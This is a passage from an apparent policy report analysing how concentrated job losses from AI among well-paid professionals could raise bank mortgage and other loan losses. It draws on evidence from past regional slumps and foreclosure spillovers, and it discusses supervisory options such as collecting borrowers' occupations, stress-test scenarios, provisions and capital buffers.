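The bank's other $20 billion of loans could do more harm than its mortgages, because the same layoffs would hurt some of them. Suppose those loans include $4 billion of credit card debt, $5 billion of loans on office buildings and $2 billion of loans to software companies. If the cards and offices lose 10% and the software loans lose 15%, the bank loses $1.2 billion on top of the $72 million it loses on mortgages. With the recalculated risk weights, its CET1 ratio drops to about 5.9%, well inside the buffer. These loss rates are invented, although the one for cards is below the 17.1% in the Federal Reserve's recession scenario. The bank's earnings of $1.4 billion would still cover the combined loss if they held up.

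Cards and car loans tend to go bad earlier than mortgages. In Canada, CMHC found that delinquency on cards and lines of credit rose proportionally faster among people with mortgages than among people without one in the year to mid-2026. Bankruptcies rose 25% among mortgage holders and 5% among everyone else, though mortgage holders started from a much lower level. A rise in card arrears among a bank's professional customers would be a useful warning, because people who lose their jobs may miss card payments before mortgage payments.

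Office loans are also exposed, because an insurer that needs 300 accountants instead of 500 will not renew the lease on all its floors, and the landlord relies on that rent to repay its loan. If a city loses professional jobs, its office loans and large mortgages could therefore run into trouble at the same time, and a local bank is likely to have made both.

Software companies could lose customers to AI tools that do the same job, or they could overspend on AI. The Chicago Fed's *AI tail risk for banks* estimates that the average bank's loans to AI-adjacent industries equal about 0.8% of its total assets and are delinquent at about the same rate as its other loans. It warns that in a rare bad event, stress in one of these industries could spread to others. Central Banking's *Chicago Fed study points to AI tail risk for US banks* gives the study's example of software companies that come under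 pressure and can no longer keep up their infrastructure spending.

These exposures would not all lose money in the same scenario. If AI works well enough to replace accountants, loans to data centres should be repaid and software companies that sell AI may prosper. If AI disappoints, data-centre loans go bad but the accountants keep their jobs. A bank that lends to both accountants and data centres therefore has a partial hedge, unless AI replaces workers without earning its developers much money.

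The capital rules are strict about overlap between types of loan. Banks using the internal ratings-based approach add up the requirements for mortgages, cards and business loans, all of which assume the same one-in-a-thousand year. The total is not reduced for the chance that cards do badly while mortgages do well. But within each type of loan, the rules don't account for many of the borrowers sharing an occupation.

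Banks cannot easily see some of their own exposures. They increasingly lend to private credit funds, which lend to companies, including software firms. American Banker's *AI and private credit are goading banks back into the risk game* quotes Rene Jones, the chief executive of M&T Bank, as saying that banks lacked "that full transparency, as much as we would like". Furman takes some comfort from how nervous everyone is about this kind of lending, because he thinks the real danger lies in assets that people believe are completely safe. He was writing about the financing of the AI boom, but large mortgages to well-paid professionals fit that description better than loans to software companies.

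Job losses could also strain a bank's funding. Lenders that specialise in well-paid customers often hold their savings too, and laid-off professionals would draw on those savings to pay their mortgages. First Republic, a San Francisco bank known for large mortgages to wealthy customers, failed in 2023 even though hardly any of its borrowers had defaulted. Rising interest rates had wiped out much of the market value of its low-rate mortgages, and depositors withdrew about $100 billion in a single quarter. A similar bank facing an AI shock might lose its depositors' confidence long before its CET1 ratio fell close to 7%.

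## House prices, spending and lending after concentrated job losses

Doubling the LGD hurt the hypothetical bank in the previous section more than tripling the layoffs did. LGD depends mainly on house prices, and when many well-paid people in one city lose their jobs at once, the prices of their homes and their neighbours' homes are likely to fall. Lower prices can then cause other people to lose their jobs.

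### The loop and its multiplier

Suppose insurers and software companies in one city lay off thousands of people. The damage would spread in roughly this order:

1. The people laid off stop looking for homes to buy, and some who own homes have to sell. Colleagues who fear they will be next also put off buying.
2. With fewer buyers and more homes for sale, prices fall.
3. Homeowners who still have jobs feel poorer and can borrow less against their homes, so they spend less. The people laid off cut their spending even more.
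4. Restaurants, shops and builders lose customers and cut staff.
5. Banks see more missed payments and lower home values. They ask for larger down payments and lend less to local firms, which removes more buyers and more jobs.

The new job losses then start another round. If each job lost leads to m further job losses in the next round, the rounds add up to

Total job losses = initial job losses ÷ (1 − m)

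With an m of 0.4, 10,000 layoffs lead to 4,000 more, then 1,600, and so on, for a total of about 16,700. Three things contribute to m: the lost pay of the people laid off, the fall in house prices, and tighter lending. The house-price part is itself a product:

m from housing = home value lost per job lost × spending cut per dollar of home value lost × jobs lost per dollar of spending cut

Suppose a city has a million workers and 500,000 owner-occupied homes worth $800,000 each, or $400 billion in total. Employers lay off 30,000 professionals, and house prices fall 10%, which reduces the homes' total value by $40 billion. If homeowners cut their spending by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar lost, they spend $2.0 to $2.8 billion less. If half of that would have gone to local businesses, and those businesses cut one job for every $150,000 of lost sales, another 6,700 to 9,300 people lose their jobs.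 That is 0.22 to 0.31 additional job losses for each original layoff, which is the housing part of m.

The 5 to 7 cents is a measured figure, and the other numbers are invented. Economists have also measured how much people cut their spending after ordinary layoffs, and how far local jobs fall when housing wealth does. Estimates of how layoffs affect house prices have to come from a few regional slumps that differ a great deal. The effect on lending is the least certain, since the best evidence comes from 2008, when banks across the country were in trouble for other reasons.

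The formula also assumes that the same kind of people lose their jobs in every round, but people who lose their jobs in different rounds have different mortgage debts. The 30,000 professionals might owe $400,000 each, or $12 billion in total. The 8,000 or so people who lose their jobs in the next round are mostly waiters, shop staff and cleaners, many of whom rent. If they owe an average of $60,000 each, they add 27% to the job losses but only 4% to the mortgage debt of people out of work.

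The second round matters to a bank mainly because it lowers the value of every home in the city, including the homes of people who default for unrelated reasons. A bank loses nothing on a loan of 80% of the home's value until the price has fallen by about 11%, so a second round that deepens the fall from 5% to 8% barely affects it, but one that deepens the fall from 15% to 25% greatly increases its losses.

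### Household debt, spending and jobs after 2007

House prices fell by very different amounts across the United States between 2006 and 2009. Mian, Rao and Sufi (2013), in *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump*, used those differences to estimate how much people cut spending when their homes lose value. Where housing losses reduced households' net worth by 10%, spending fell by 6% to 8%. On average, people cut spending by 5 to 7 cents per dollar of lost housing value, the figure used above, and the cut was larger in zip codes where people were poorer or owed more.

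Well-paid professionals with big mortgages have a lot of debt but are not poor, so it is hard to say whether their neighbourhoods would respond more or less than average.

Falling house prices can also reduce employment, because restaurants and shops depend on local spending. A factory that sells across the country is much less affected by nearby house prices. *What Explains the 2007–2009 Drop in Employment?* (Mian and Sufi, 2014) found that the counties that lost the most housing wealth also lost the most jobs in businesses that serve local customers. Tighter lending, the collapse in construction and uncertainty about government policy did not explain the pattern. A 2012 draft of the paper attributed almost 4 million lost jobs, 65% of the losses in its data, to the fall in household demand.

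Mian and Sufi also found little sign that local economies adjusted. Businesses that sell to the rest of the country did not expand significantly in the hard-hit counties, so they did not hire the workers shops and restaurants had laid off. That makes the loop more damaging, because people who lose service jobs in the second round may stay out of work for a long time.

One dispute that affects how these results apply to AI is about household debt. Equitable Growth's *How important was leverage after the U.S. housing bubble burst?* describes work by Kaplan, Mitman and Violante, who found that debt explained little more of the fall in spending once they accounted for the fall in house prices. If they are right, people who own their homes outright also cut back when prices fall, and a bank that looks only at its borrowers' debts will underestimate how much local spending could fall.

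The other is about banks. Mondragon (2015) explains in *How does household credit affect employment?* that some economists blame the job losses of 2007–09 on lenders who cut credit to firms, and others on lenders who cut credit to households. Chodorow-Reich (2014) estimated that the withdrawal of credit caused between a third and a half of the job losses at small and medium firms in his sample in the year after Lehman Brothers failed. He compared firms that had borrowed from healthier banks with firms that had borrowed from weaker ones, while Mian and Sufi compared counties, so both could be right.

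If banks stayed healthy during an AI shock, this lending effect would probably be much weaker than in 2008, except in cities that depend on one or two local lenders whose borrowers are losing their jobs.

### Foreclosures and the house next door

Foreclosures also lower the prices of nearby homes. Campbell, Giglio and Pathak (2011) studied home sales in Massachusetts and found that foreclosed homes sold for 27% less on average than similar homes, and that each foreclosure lowered the price of a home within about a twentieth of a mile by around 1%.

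Gupta (2019) estimated that each foreclosure leads to 0.3 to 0.6 more within a tenth of a mile, partly because house prices drop and partly because people feel less ashamed of defaulting when their neighbours have. If each additional foreclosure had the same effect, ten foreclosures would eventually become between 14 and 25.

A recent model shows how a stress test could include this. Valle, Kandhai and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades*, simulate up to 6,000 mortgage holders in the Dutch province of Limburg, month by month. Floods damage homes and raise unemployment. A household defaults if it runs out of money. It may also default while it can still pay, if its debts are heavy and the neighbourhood has declined badly. The value of each home is

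Home value = undamaged value × (1 − flood damage) × (1 − δ)ⁿ

where n is the number of foreclosures nearby in the previous month and δ is the share of value that each one takes away. With a δ of 0.15, two foreclosures reduce the value of the homes around them by 28%.

In the worst flood scenario, the foreclosure rate rises from 0.42% to 0.91% a year, even with δ set to zero. With a δ of 0.15, foreclosures occur either alone or in cascades, usually of 100 to 200 homes. The share in large cascades rises from 31% without floods to 45% in the worst scenario.

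These numbers shouldn't go into a test of AI job losses. Valle and colleagues did not estimate the discount δ. The 0.15 they call moderate is about fifteen times the 1% that the Massachusetts study found, though in the model the discount lasts only a month. The results are also very sensitive to δ, since without floods, spillovers multiply the foreclosure rate by 1.5 when δ is 0.15 and by 4.6 when it is 0.20. Most of the extra foreclosures come from households that could still pay, whereas Ganong and Noel found that such defaults are rare.

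For stress testing AI job losses, the method is more useful than the results. A modeller could replace the flood map with a map of where accountants and programmers live, start the cascades with layoffs, and use a δ close to the measured value. Running the model with and without spillovers would show how much of the damage comes from defaults being close together. A later version would need to let house prices respond to selling across the city, because Valle and colleagues hold the general price level fixed.

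### Three earlier shocks

Regional slumps are the only direct evidence of how much layoffs in one line of work lower house prices. All three slumps in the table began with job losses concentrated in one or a few industries.

| | Texas, 1980s | Alberta after 2014 | US areas exposed to Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shock | Houston lost about one job in seven | Unemployment rose from about 4.5% to 9% | 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs across the country |
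| Duration | About five years | About two years to the peak | More than a decade |
| House prices | Fell about 30% in Houston | Fell 5% to 15% in Calgary | Rose until 2006, then fell with the national market |
| Mortgages | Many foreclosures and failed lenders | Serious arrears roughly doubled, to around 0.5% | More arrears and foreclosures in 2008–11 |

Texas in the 1980s is the worst case. Oil prices slid early in the decade and collapsed in 1986. That May, the Los Angeles Times (1986) described a "chain reaction" that was cutting property values and had set off a regional banking crisis. Nine of the state's ten largest banking groups eventually failed or had to find a buyer.

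*Banking Problems in the Southwest*, part of the FDIC's history of the decade, identifies Texas as the state most affected by the oil cycle. Savings and loans, which specialised in mortgages, also failed there. According to Financial History (2020), Texas accounted for 18% of the failed institutions that the federal clean-up agency handled but 29.2% of its costs, so a failure in Texas cost nearly twice as much on average as one elsewhere.

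Texan lenders had financed the oil companies, their office buildings and their employees' homes, and all of these loans went bad together. A lender in a technology city could make the same mistake. The optimism about the local industry also looks similar. According to Financial History, regional banks encouraged the oil companies' bets.

Much of the rest was specific to that period. Builders had put up far more homes and offices than Houston needed, and savings and loans had taken reckless risks after Congress loosened their rules. State law had also restricted branching, which made it hard for Texan banks to spread their lending. The largest American banks now lend across the country. San Francisco and Seattle have not overbuilt homes in the same way, but prices there depend on very high salaries and could fall a long way without them, even with no overbuilding.

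Alberta is probably a closer match. The people hit there included engineers and geologists with good pay and large mortgages. Unemployment roughly doubled, yet about 99.5% of mortgages stayed out of serious arrears and no big Canadian bank got into trouble. Alberta law generally prevents lenders from pursuing individual borrowers for more than the home on uninsured mortgages, much as California law does for home purchases, yet few people seem to have walked away from their loans. But arrears stayed high for years after unemployment peaked, so a two-year test would have missed some of the damage.

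Several things that helped Albertans might not help professionals displaced by AI. The Bank of Canada cut interest rates twice in 2015. Oil workers could wait for oil prices to recover, and people who had moved to Alberta for work could go back to provinces with more jobs. An accountant who lost work to AI in Seattle would find much the same job market in Chicago.

The slow shock from Chinese imports is the most instructive about debt. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimated that between 1999 and 2011 it eliminated the 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs shown in the table. Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues (2022), in *Import Competition and Household Debt*, used credit records for 5% of Americans with a credit history to study how household borrowing changed. They measured each area's exposure by the cost of shipping the goods it made, since foreign producers compete more easily in goods that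 are cheap to ship.

Between 1999 and 2007, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's exposure to import competition raised household debt by 2 to 4 percentage points. People mostly borrowed by taking cash out of homes they already owned, in areas where house prices had risen strongly. Barrot and colleagues found no effect on cash taken out where price growth was weak. They also found that workers in exposed areas underestimated how long import competition would keep them unemployed, which would explain why people borrowed to get through what seemed like a temporary setback.

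When house prices fell, borrowers in the most affected areas became more likely to miss mortgage payments and lose their homes. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, exposed areas had generally had lower delinquency rates than other areas from 2000 to 2007. A lender that judged these areas by that record would have underestimated their risk.

Professionals in expensive cities could follow the same path, since many have a lot of home equity. The earlier household with a $1.2 million home and a $600,000 mortgage looked like a safe borrower. Suppose its main earner loses their career and the household borrows $50,000 a year against the home for four years. It then owes $800,000, ignoring repayments. If the home's price falls 25%, to $900,000, selling costs of 10% leave $810,000, which only just covers the debt. Without the extra borrowing, the household would have had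 $210,000 left after repaying the mortgage.

Borrowing on that scale is harder now than in 2005 because lenders check incomes more carefully. Even back then, they turned down more refinancing applications in exposed areas. People who already have a home equity line could still draw on it after a layoff. Factory towns had lower incomes and cheaper homes than San Francisco, so the amounts would be different.

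The import shock also gives a disputed estimate of the housing part of the multiplier. Xu, Ma and Feenstra (2023), in *Magnification of the ‘China shock’ through the U.S. housing market*, found that accounting for housing reduced the estimated direct effect of imports on manufacturing jobs by 26% to 31%. If housing caused that share of the losses, another 35 to 45 jobs were lost through housing for every 100 lost directly. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *Response to Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma, and Yuan Xu’s Comment*, objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that the method mistook the effect of imports for an effect of house prices.

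The same objection would apply to an AI shock. If layoffs and falling house prices hit a city together, local data cannot easily separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost because house prices fell. If a supervisor's estimates of job losses already include the effect of falling house prices, adding a housing multiplier would count some of the losses twice.

### Meng and Chen's model of an AI slump

In March 2026 Meng and Chen posted a model of how rapid AI adoption could cause a national slump. In November they replaced it online with the study of job-market evidence described earlier. The March version is still useful because it contains many of the assumptions behind Citrini's story as equations.

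The model has three mechanisms. In the first, which Meng and Chen call the displacement spiral, firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and firms with falling sales replace more workers to save money. New tasks for people slow the spiral and can stop it. In the second, "Ghost GDP", AI produces output whose income goes mostly to the owners of capital, who spend less of it than workers would, so GDP can keep growing while spending falls. In the third, AI agents search and compare for customers, which shrinks the margins of firms that profit because customers find this tedious, such as travel booking sites.

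Ghost GDP depends on how much workers and owners of capital each spend. Meng and Chen assume that workers spend 85 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 15 cents. American workers receive about 56% of income, so 54 cents of each dollar produced gets spent. If their share fell to 46%, only 47 cents would. But Meng and Chen cite research that puts spending from capital income at 30 to 40 cents per dollar. At 35 cents, total spending would fall from 63 cents to 58, a drop of 5 cents instead of 7. They use the lower figure because their spending equation requires the two spending rates to add up to one. This makes the test harsher.

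High earners' spending amplifies the shock. In the model, the top fifth of households by income accounts for 59% of spending and is the most exposed to AI. After a 10% income shock, that fifth contributes 3.54 points of the 3.92-point fall in total spending.

The simulations assume that AI capability grows by 5%, 20% or 40% a year and that the government provides no help. With 5% growth, workers' share of income falls slowly. With 20% growth, spending falls by 5% to 12% over ten years. Spending also fell by 5% in the 2007–09 recession, but in under two years. Meng and Chen also ran 2,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. The 14% figure depends on the ranges that Meng and Chen chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

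The model covers mortgages in much less detail. Its default equation compares income with debt payments, but its list of parameters doesn't include house prices, the part of the loop that matters most for a bank's LGD. In Meng and Chen's example, a prime borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a 2.1% chance of default a year. A permanent 20% pay cut raises that to 18.1%, and a 30% cut raises it to 40.3%.

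A borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a DSR of 67%, far above what a prime borrower normally has. The household in the opening section has a DSR of 23%. The same equation gives that household almost no chance of default even after its income halves. This is too optimistic because the equation ignores food, taxes and other living costs. The example shows that default risk climbs faster as a borrower gets close to the limit, but it gives very little information about how many prime borrowers are close to it.

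Meng and Chen acknowledge that a mortgage crisis requires more than this. The income losses have to last and hit many borrowers at once, and lenders have to be unable or unwilling to change the loan terms. They also call the self-reinforcing spiral speculative.

### When the offsetting forces reach borrowers

The case against a spiral is strong for the economy as a whole. AI makes firms more productive, competition pushes them to pass on some of the savings as lower prices, growing firms create new kinds of jobs, and central banks can cut interest rates if demand is weak. Acemoglu, whose work Meng and Chen used for one of their parameters, estimated that AI would add only about 0.7% to 1.6% to GDP over a decade. That estimate dates from 2024 and may be too low for today's systems, but his model has no spiral. For banks, the risk is that indebted households that lost their pay run out of savings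 before these benefits reach them.

Central banks can cut interest rates within weeks or months, but they may see no reason to if AI keeps the economy growing strongly. Rate cuts quickly lower payments on adjustable-rate mortgages. They help a laid-off American with a fixed-rate mortgage only indirectly, by letting buyers pay more for the home.

Lower consumer prices would cover the monthly shortfall for some households but not others, because mortgage payments stay the same. The web developer and nurse in the earlier example spend $4,500 a month on essentials, so they would save $450 a month if those became 10% cheaper. That would more than cover their $250 shortfall if the developer found a job with take-home pay 30% lower, and would cover half of their $900 shortfall if take-home pay were 40% lower. If the developer stayed out of work, the household would still be more than $4,000 short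 each month. The saving would be smaller if AI made software and legal advice cheaper but did not lower the price of food, childcare or health care.

New jobs would solve the problem, but they would probably come too late for the first people laid off. The couple's savings run out in month 8, while Meng and Chen estimate that retraining and similar labour market changes take three to ten years. Jobs that appeared in the third year would help the city recover and bring back home buyers, but the couple would already have sold or defaulted. The new jobs might also go to younger people or to other cities.

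Productivity gains reach shareholders and the employees of successful AI companies first. Many of those employees live and buy homes in San Francisco and Seattle, alongside the programmers who might lose their jobs. Their demand could support local house prices, in which case banks would recover most of what they had lent to borrowers who default. RiskSpan's test applied its largest house-price falls to the cities with the highest exposure scores, including San Francisco. Prices might fall further in a city with many insurers, banks and law firms but few AI companies, because it would have the layoffs without the new buyers.

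## What supervisors could ask of banks

A bank that lends mostly in a city of insurance offices has probably recorded nearly every borrower's job on the application form, and its supervisor could ask for that information at little cost. Supervisors could also run an exploratory scenario, press banks to set money aside, or require more capital. Each step costs banks and borrowers more than the one before.

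### Collecting occupations

The Federal Reserve could add an occupation field to the form on which large banks report each mortgage, after publishing the proposal and taking comments. The FCA, which regulates British mortgage lending, could do the same for Product Sales Data. This would be harder for the European Central Bank, because the regulation behind AnaCredit excludes household loans and would need amending.

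Lenders would have to convert borrowers' job titles into occupation codes. The US government's standard classification has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups, and software can match most job titles to it. For a first estimate, a bank could code a random sample of 5,000 borrowers instead of all of them. If an occupational group made up 10% of borrowers, the sample would let the supervisor estimate that share to within about one percentage point.

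Occupation codes from mortgage applications go out of date. For current figures, each bank could send its list of borrowers to the national statistics office, which would look up their jobs and return only totals, such as the mortgage debt that software developers in each region owe to that bank. Norway and Denmark are best placed to do this because their registers already record occupations. British payroll returns and most American ones record pay but not occupation, so a match there would show only that a borrower's income had dropped.

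Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, regularly collects household-level records of new mortgages from banks and calculates how many borrowers could still make their payments if interest rates rose or they lost their jobs. It drew on this evidence when it tightened repayment rules in 2016 and 2018. The calculation relies on income, debts and home values, so asking for borrowers' occupations would add one field to the records.

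The main objection to collecting borrowers' occupations is privacy. If a rural county has one orthodontist, a record of an orthodontist there who borrowed $900,000 identifies a person. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau faced the same problem when it expanded the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act data, so it withheld credit scores and addresses from the public files and gave borrowers' ages only in bands. Supervisors could likewise publish data by the 23 major occupational groups and keep the detailed codes to themselves. A central file of jobs, incomes and debts would still attract hackers, which is a good reason to prefer the statistics office's totals where a country can produce them.

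### What the climate tests found

Supervisors have already tested banks against climate risk, which is slow and structural and could not be estimated from past defaults. *Climate aware lending allocation under NGFS scenarios* (2026) argues for using scenarios in such cases. A scenario lets a bank trace a new kind of shock, such as job losses from AI, through to its borrowers even without past examples in its data.

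In June 2021 the Bank of England launched a climate exercise in which the largest British banks and insurers projected their losses over 30 years under three scenarios. The Bank said beforehand that it would not use the results to set capital requirements. It reported in 2022 that climate risks could reduce annual profits by an average of 10–15% if firms did not respond effectively.

The European Central Bank ran its 2021 climate stress test with its own staff and data, covering about four million companies and 1,600 banks. It projected that by 2050, the average bank's corporate loans would be 8% more likely to default if governments did nothing about climate change than after an orderly transition. The most vulnerable loan portfolios would be 30% more likely to default than in 2020.

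In 2022 the ECB asked 104 banks to take part in a climate stress test. About 60% of them had no framework for running such tests. The 41 banks that projected losses estimated a total of about €70 billion, which the ECB warned significantly understated the risk because data were scarce and the banks' models were crude. It then set deadlines for banks to manage climate risk properly, the last at the end of 2024.

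A first AI test would probably be most useful for showing how many banks can say what their borrowers do for a living. Like the finding about the 60%, that result would not depend on any scenario. A test of a poorly measured risk also produces a number that mostly reflects its assumptions, and a low number may reassure people when it should not. Critics of exploratory tests can point to the €70 billion as an example.

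*Climate Risk Stress Testing in California* (2026) argues that a good test should answer five questions: where a bank is exposed, which hazards matter, which borrowers are most fragile, how property values and local markets interact, and what change in capital or pricing follows. It also predicts that lenders concentrated in one area would lose more than others with a similar mix of business. To check this, a stress test for AI job losses would need to report results for small regional lenders, since the largest banks spread their loans widely.

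### A model scenario

An AI scenario could look like the one below. Its settings are based on evidence from earlier sections where there is any, and are otherwise judgements.

| Element | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | All those with a task-based exposure rating of 50% or more | A published rating stops supervisors from picking occupations themselves |
| Jobs cut | Exposure × 0.60 × 0.39, which is 19% for translators, 15% for web developers, 14% for secretaries and 12% for financial analysts | Fast adoption, with the largest cut per unit of AI use that current data allow |
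| Pay of those who keep their jobs | 10% lower | Close to the result in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario |
| Speed | All cuts within four quarters | Too fast for employers to rely on people quitting |
| Time out of work | Six months for half, one year for a quarter, two years for a quarter | A judgement; the last group will use up most savings |
| Pay in the new job | 75% of the old | The long-run loss after mass layoffs |
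| House prices | Down 20% in the cities with the most exposed mortgage debt, 5% elsewhere | Between the Calgary and Houston slumps |
| Interest rates | One run with no change, one with rates two points higher | Central banks may not cut rates if the economy is growing |
| Length | Five years | Savings and severance delay defaults |

The interest rate setting is especially uncertain. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) from the BIS, a bank for central banks, simulates four long-run paths for AI, ranging from business as usual to "transformative AI", and calculates a separate natural rate of interest for each. The natural rate is the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. A supervisor therefore cannot derive a single interest rate just from assuming that AI advances, and running the test with two rates takes little extra work.

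The table omits national unemployment because it follows from the job cuts. Banks would also need to run a control, which RiskSpan's exercise lacked, that spreads the same number of layoffs evenly across all borrowers.

The hypothetical bank with $40 billion of mortgages shows how the comparison works. If its exposed borrowers are 20% of the total but owe 30% of the debt, or $12 billion, and 14% of them lose their jobs, the people laid off owe $1.68 billion. If the same number of layoffs were spread evenly across all borrowers, they would owe $1.12 billion. If a quarter of the laid-off borrowers default and the loss given default is 20%, the bank loses $84 million in the concentrated run and $56 million in the even one. Concentration therefore adds $28 million, and a fall in local house prices would add more.

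Supervisors could instead ask banks to write their own scenarios. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026) describes an exercise in which 110 euro-area banks each designed a severe but plausible geopolitical scenario that would cut their CET1 ratio by three percentage points. The ECB uses the results in its annual review of each bank but not directly in setting its capital guidance, according to Forvis Mazars' *The ECB will reverse stress-test banks on geopolitical risks in 2026*.

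Applied to AI, the same method would have the hypothetical bank work out how many layoffs would cut its capital ratio from 12% to 9%. About 22% of its exposed borrowers would have to lose their jobs, assuming risk weights are recalculated and the bank has no earnings. A bank that did this calculation itself might learn more than one that filled in a supervisor's template, but it would also have an incentive to choose a scenario that looked implausible.

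### What people proposed in 2026

Most of the AI scenarios that academics and officials proposed in 2026 are about AI failing or becoming dangerous, and few concern what happens to borrowers when it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the paper behind his Jackson Hole warning, Brunnermeier recommends that central banks' standard tests require banks to show they can switch to another AI model if a widely used one fails, is compromised or is suddenly withdrawn. He also recommends testing for abrupt changes in the value of software and AI companies. Mendonca and Baily, writing on interest.co.nz, call for AI-specific scenarios such as the failure of a major cloud provider.

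Hurlin and Pérignon's call for stress tests that account for borrowers' occupations is the only proposal that deals with mortgages. They have already built such a test on synthetic data, so a supervisor with real loan records could start from it.

Officials have discussed AI job losses more than they have tested banks for them. ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount* reports a warning from the ECB's annual forum in Sintra that disruption to the job market, among other things, could outpace regulators. In *The AI Threat to Financial Stability* (2026), Judge notes that Kevin Warsh's announcement of the Fed's AI task force mentioned employment and inflation but not financial stability. The Bank of England's current exercise on private markets includes some AI disruption, but Claims Journal describes it as a fall in AI valuations that holds back the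 technology's development, a scenario in which programmers would probably keep their jobs.

In *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (2026), Mills reports that large American banks are planning how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a big cyberattack, and that they worry about AI agents logging in to customers' accounts. The article does not mention borrowers losing their jobs. The Bank of England says some financial firms already assess how AI might affect a business before lending to it. A bank that does this for an accounting firm could also assess how AI might affect accountants' jobs before lending to them.

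Americans now have a formal way to suggest such a scenario. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 in September to seek public comment every year on its stress test scenarios and models (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026).

### Provisions and capital for individual banks

Accounting rules already allow banks to reflect occupational risk in their loan-loss provisions. Under IFRS 9, which British, Canadian and euro-area banks follow, a bank provides for one year of expected losses on a healthy loan. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, it must provide for expected losses over the loan's whole life. American banks provide for lifetime losses from the start, so a higher risk of default changes only the size of their estimate.

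One of the examples published with IFRS 9 closely resembles an AI shock. A bank lends in a region that depends on coal and expects several mines to close. It uses the employment details on mortgage applications to find the borrowers who rely on the mines, and provides for lifetime losses on their loans, even though none of them has missed a payment. A bank could treat translators the same way today if its evidence that they will lose work were as strong as the evidence that the mines will close.

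For the hypothetical bank, one year of expected losses on the $12 billion owed by exposed borrowers is $9.6 million, at a PD of 0.4% and an LGD of 20%. If the bank decided that these borrowers' credit risk had risen significantly and expected 8% of them to default eventually, it would need provisions of $192 million. That would cut its CET1 ratio by about 0.8 percentage points.

Banks' models often underestimate risk because they lack the relevant history, according to the consultancy iason (2025). In such cases, managers can add an amount to the model's estimate, called a management overlay.

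The pandemic showed the weakness of basing provisions on judgement. JPMorgan Chase added about $16 billion to its reserves in the first half of 2020. Government support then kept most borrowers paying, and the bank released $5.2 billion back into earnings in the first quarter of 2021 alone. Its forecast had been wrong, but a bank that sets aside too little cannot correct its mistake as easily. Deciding when to start provisioning is harder, because today's data show no rise in unemployment among mortgage holders in exposed jobs that would justify treating all of them like coal miners.

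Supervisors can challenge the provisions a bank sets and require it to hold more capital. European and British law allow these capital add-ons for risks that the standard formula misses, and the ECB has imposed them on banks with heavy exposure to risky corporate loans. British supervisors already have an add-on for geographic credit concentration. They could extend it to occupations, since lending mostly to one profession carries much the same risk as lending mostly to one city. The closest US equivalent is the stress capital buffer, which could reflect occupations only if the Fed added them to its model.

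Banks complain that add-ons are hard to predict and overlap with other requirements. In *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter to the Bank of England's governor, HM Treasury asks the committee, which oversees financial stability, to propose ways of removing overlaps among requirements on domestic lending. The Bank counts the geographic add-on among those requirements. Supervisors would therefore have to justify an occupation add-on during a review meant to remove overlaps. The add-on could be small, though, since covering the $28 million gap between the two runs above would take capital equal to about 0.1% of the hypothetical bank's risk-weighted assets.

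### Capital for every bank

The countercyclical capital buffer applies to all banks' lending in a country. Regulators raise it in normal times or booms and cut it when trouble comes, so that banks can use the capital to absorb losses and keep lending. The UK rate is 2%, which the Bank of England considers neutral. In March 2020 the Bank cut it from 1% to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. The Fed has the same power but has kept its rate at zero.

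European regulators can also require a capital buffer for mortgages alone. Switzerland introduced one in 2013, dropped it in March 2020 and brought it back in 2022 at 2.5% of risk-weighted home loans. Germany introduced a 2% buffer on home loans in 2023 and halved it in 2025. Belgium set its buffer at 9% for banks that use their own models, then lowered it to 6%. Basten and Koch (2015), in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing*, found that banks with little spare capital and banks that specialise in mortgages raised their mortgage rates more than competitors did in response to the Swiss buffer.

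A risk-weight floor sets a minimum risk weight for a bank's mortgages, even if the bank's own model produces a lower one. Sweden requires an average risk weight of at least 25% on home loans, and Norway raised its floor from 20% to 25% in 2025. The Netherlands varies its floor with the loan-to-value ratio.

The hypothetical bank's mortgages have a risk weight of 13.3%, so each measure would affect it very differently.

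| Measure | Extra capital needed | Can regulators release it quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation add-on covering the $28 million gap | $28 million | Possibly, at the supervisor's discretion |
| 2% buffer on mortgages only | $106 million | Yes |
| 2% buffer on all loans | $506 million | Yes |
| 25% risk-weight floor, keeping CET1 at 12% | About $560 million | No |

The mortgage buffer is small because regulators calculate it on risk-weighted loans, and these loans have low risk weights. If the model overstates how safe professionals are, the risk weights are too low and so is the buffer. The risk-weight floor does not depend on the model in this way. At a 12% layoff rate, the bank's average mortgage risk weight rises to about 25% even without the floor. If the floor were already in place, the bank's CET1 ratio would fall by only about 0.3 points instead of 2.2, because the bank would have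 raised the capital beforehand.

Brunnermeier similarly argues that regulators should in general prefer strict, blunt rules, because detailed ones give banks more to game and AI will make banks better at gaming them. A floor is blunt in this sense, and a careful lender to nurses has reason to object to facing the same floor as a careless lender to programmers.

The Bank of England argues for buffers that regulators can release because, in a downturn, a bank may cut lending to stay out of its buffer and avoid limits on dividends. Releasing the buffer lowers the capital level at which those limits apply. The Bank wants to move towards a single releasable buffer. It expects banks to take several years to rebuild buffers after a release, since a quick rebuild would discourage them from using the capital.

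Regulators released capital buffers in 2020 because the emergency was obvious. If accountants and programmers lost their jobs to AI while GDP grew, a committee looking at national figures might see no reason to release buffers. Unemployment weighted by debt would be a better trigger than the national rate, but nobody can publish it until supervisors collect data on borrowers' occupations.

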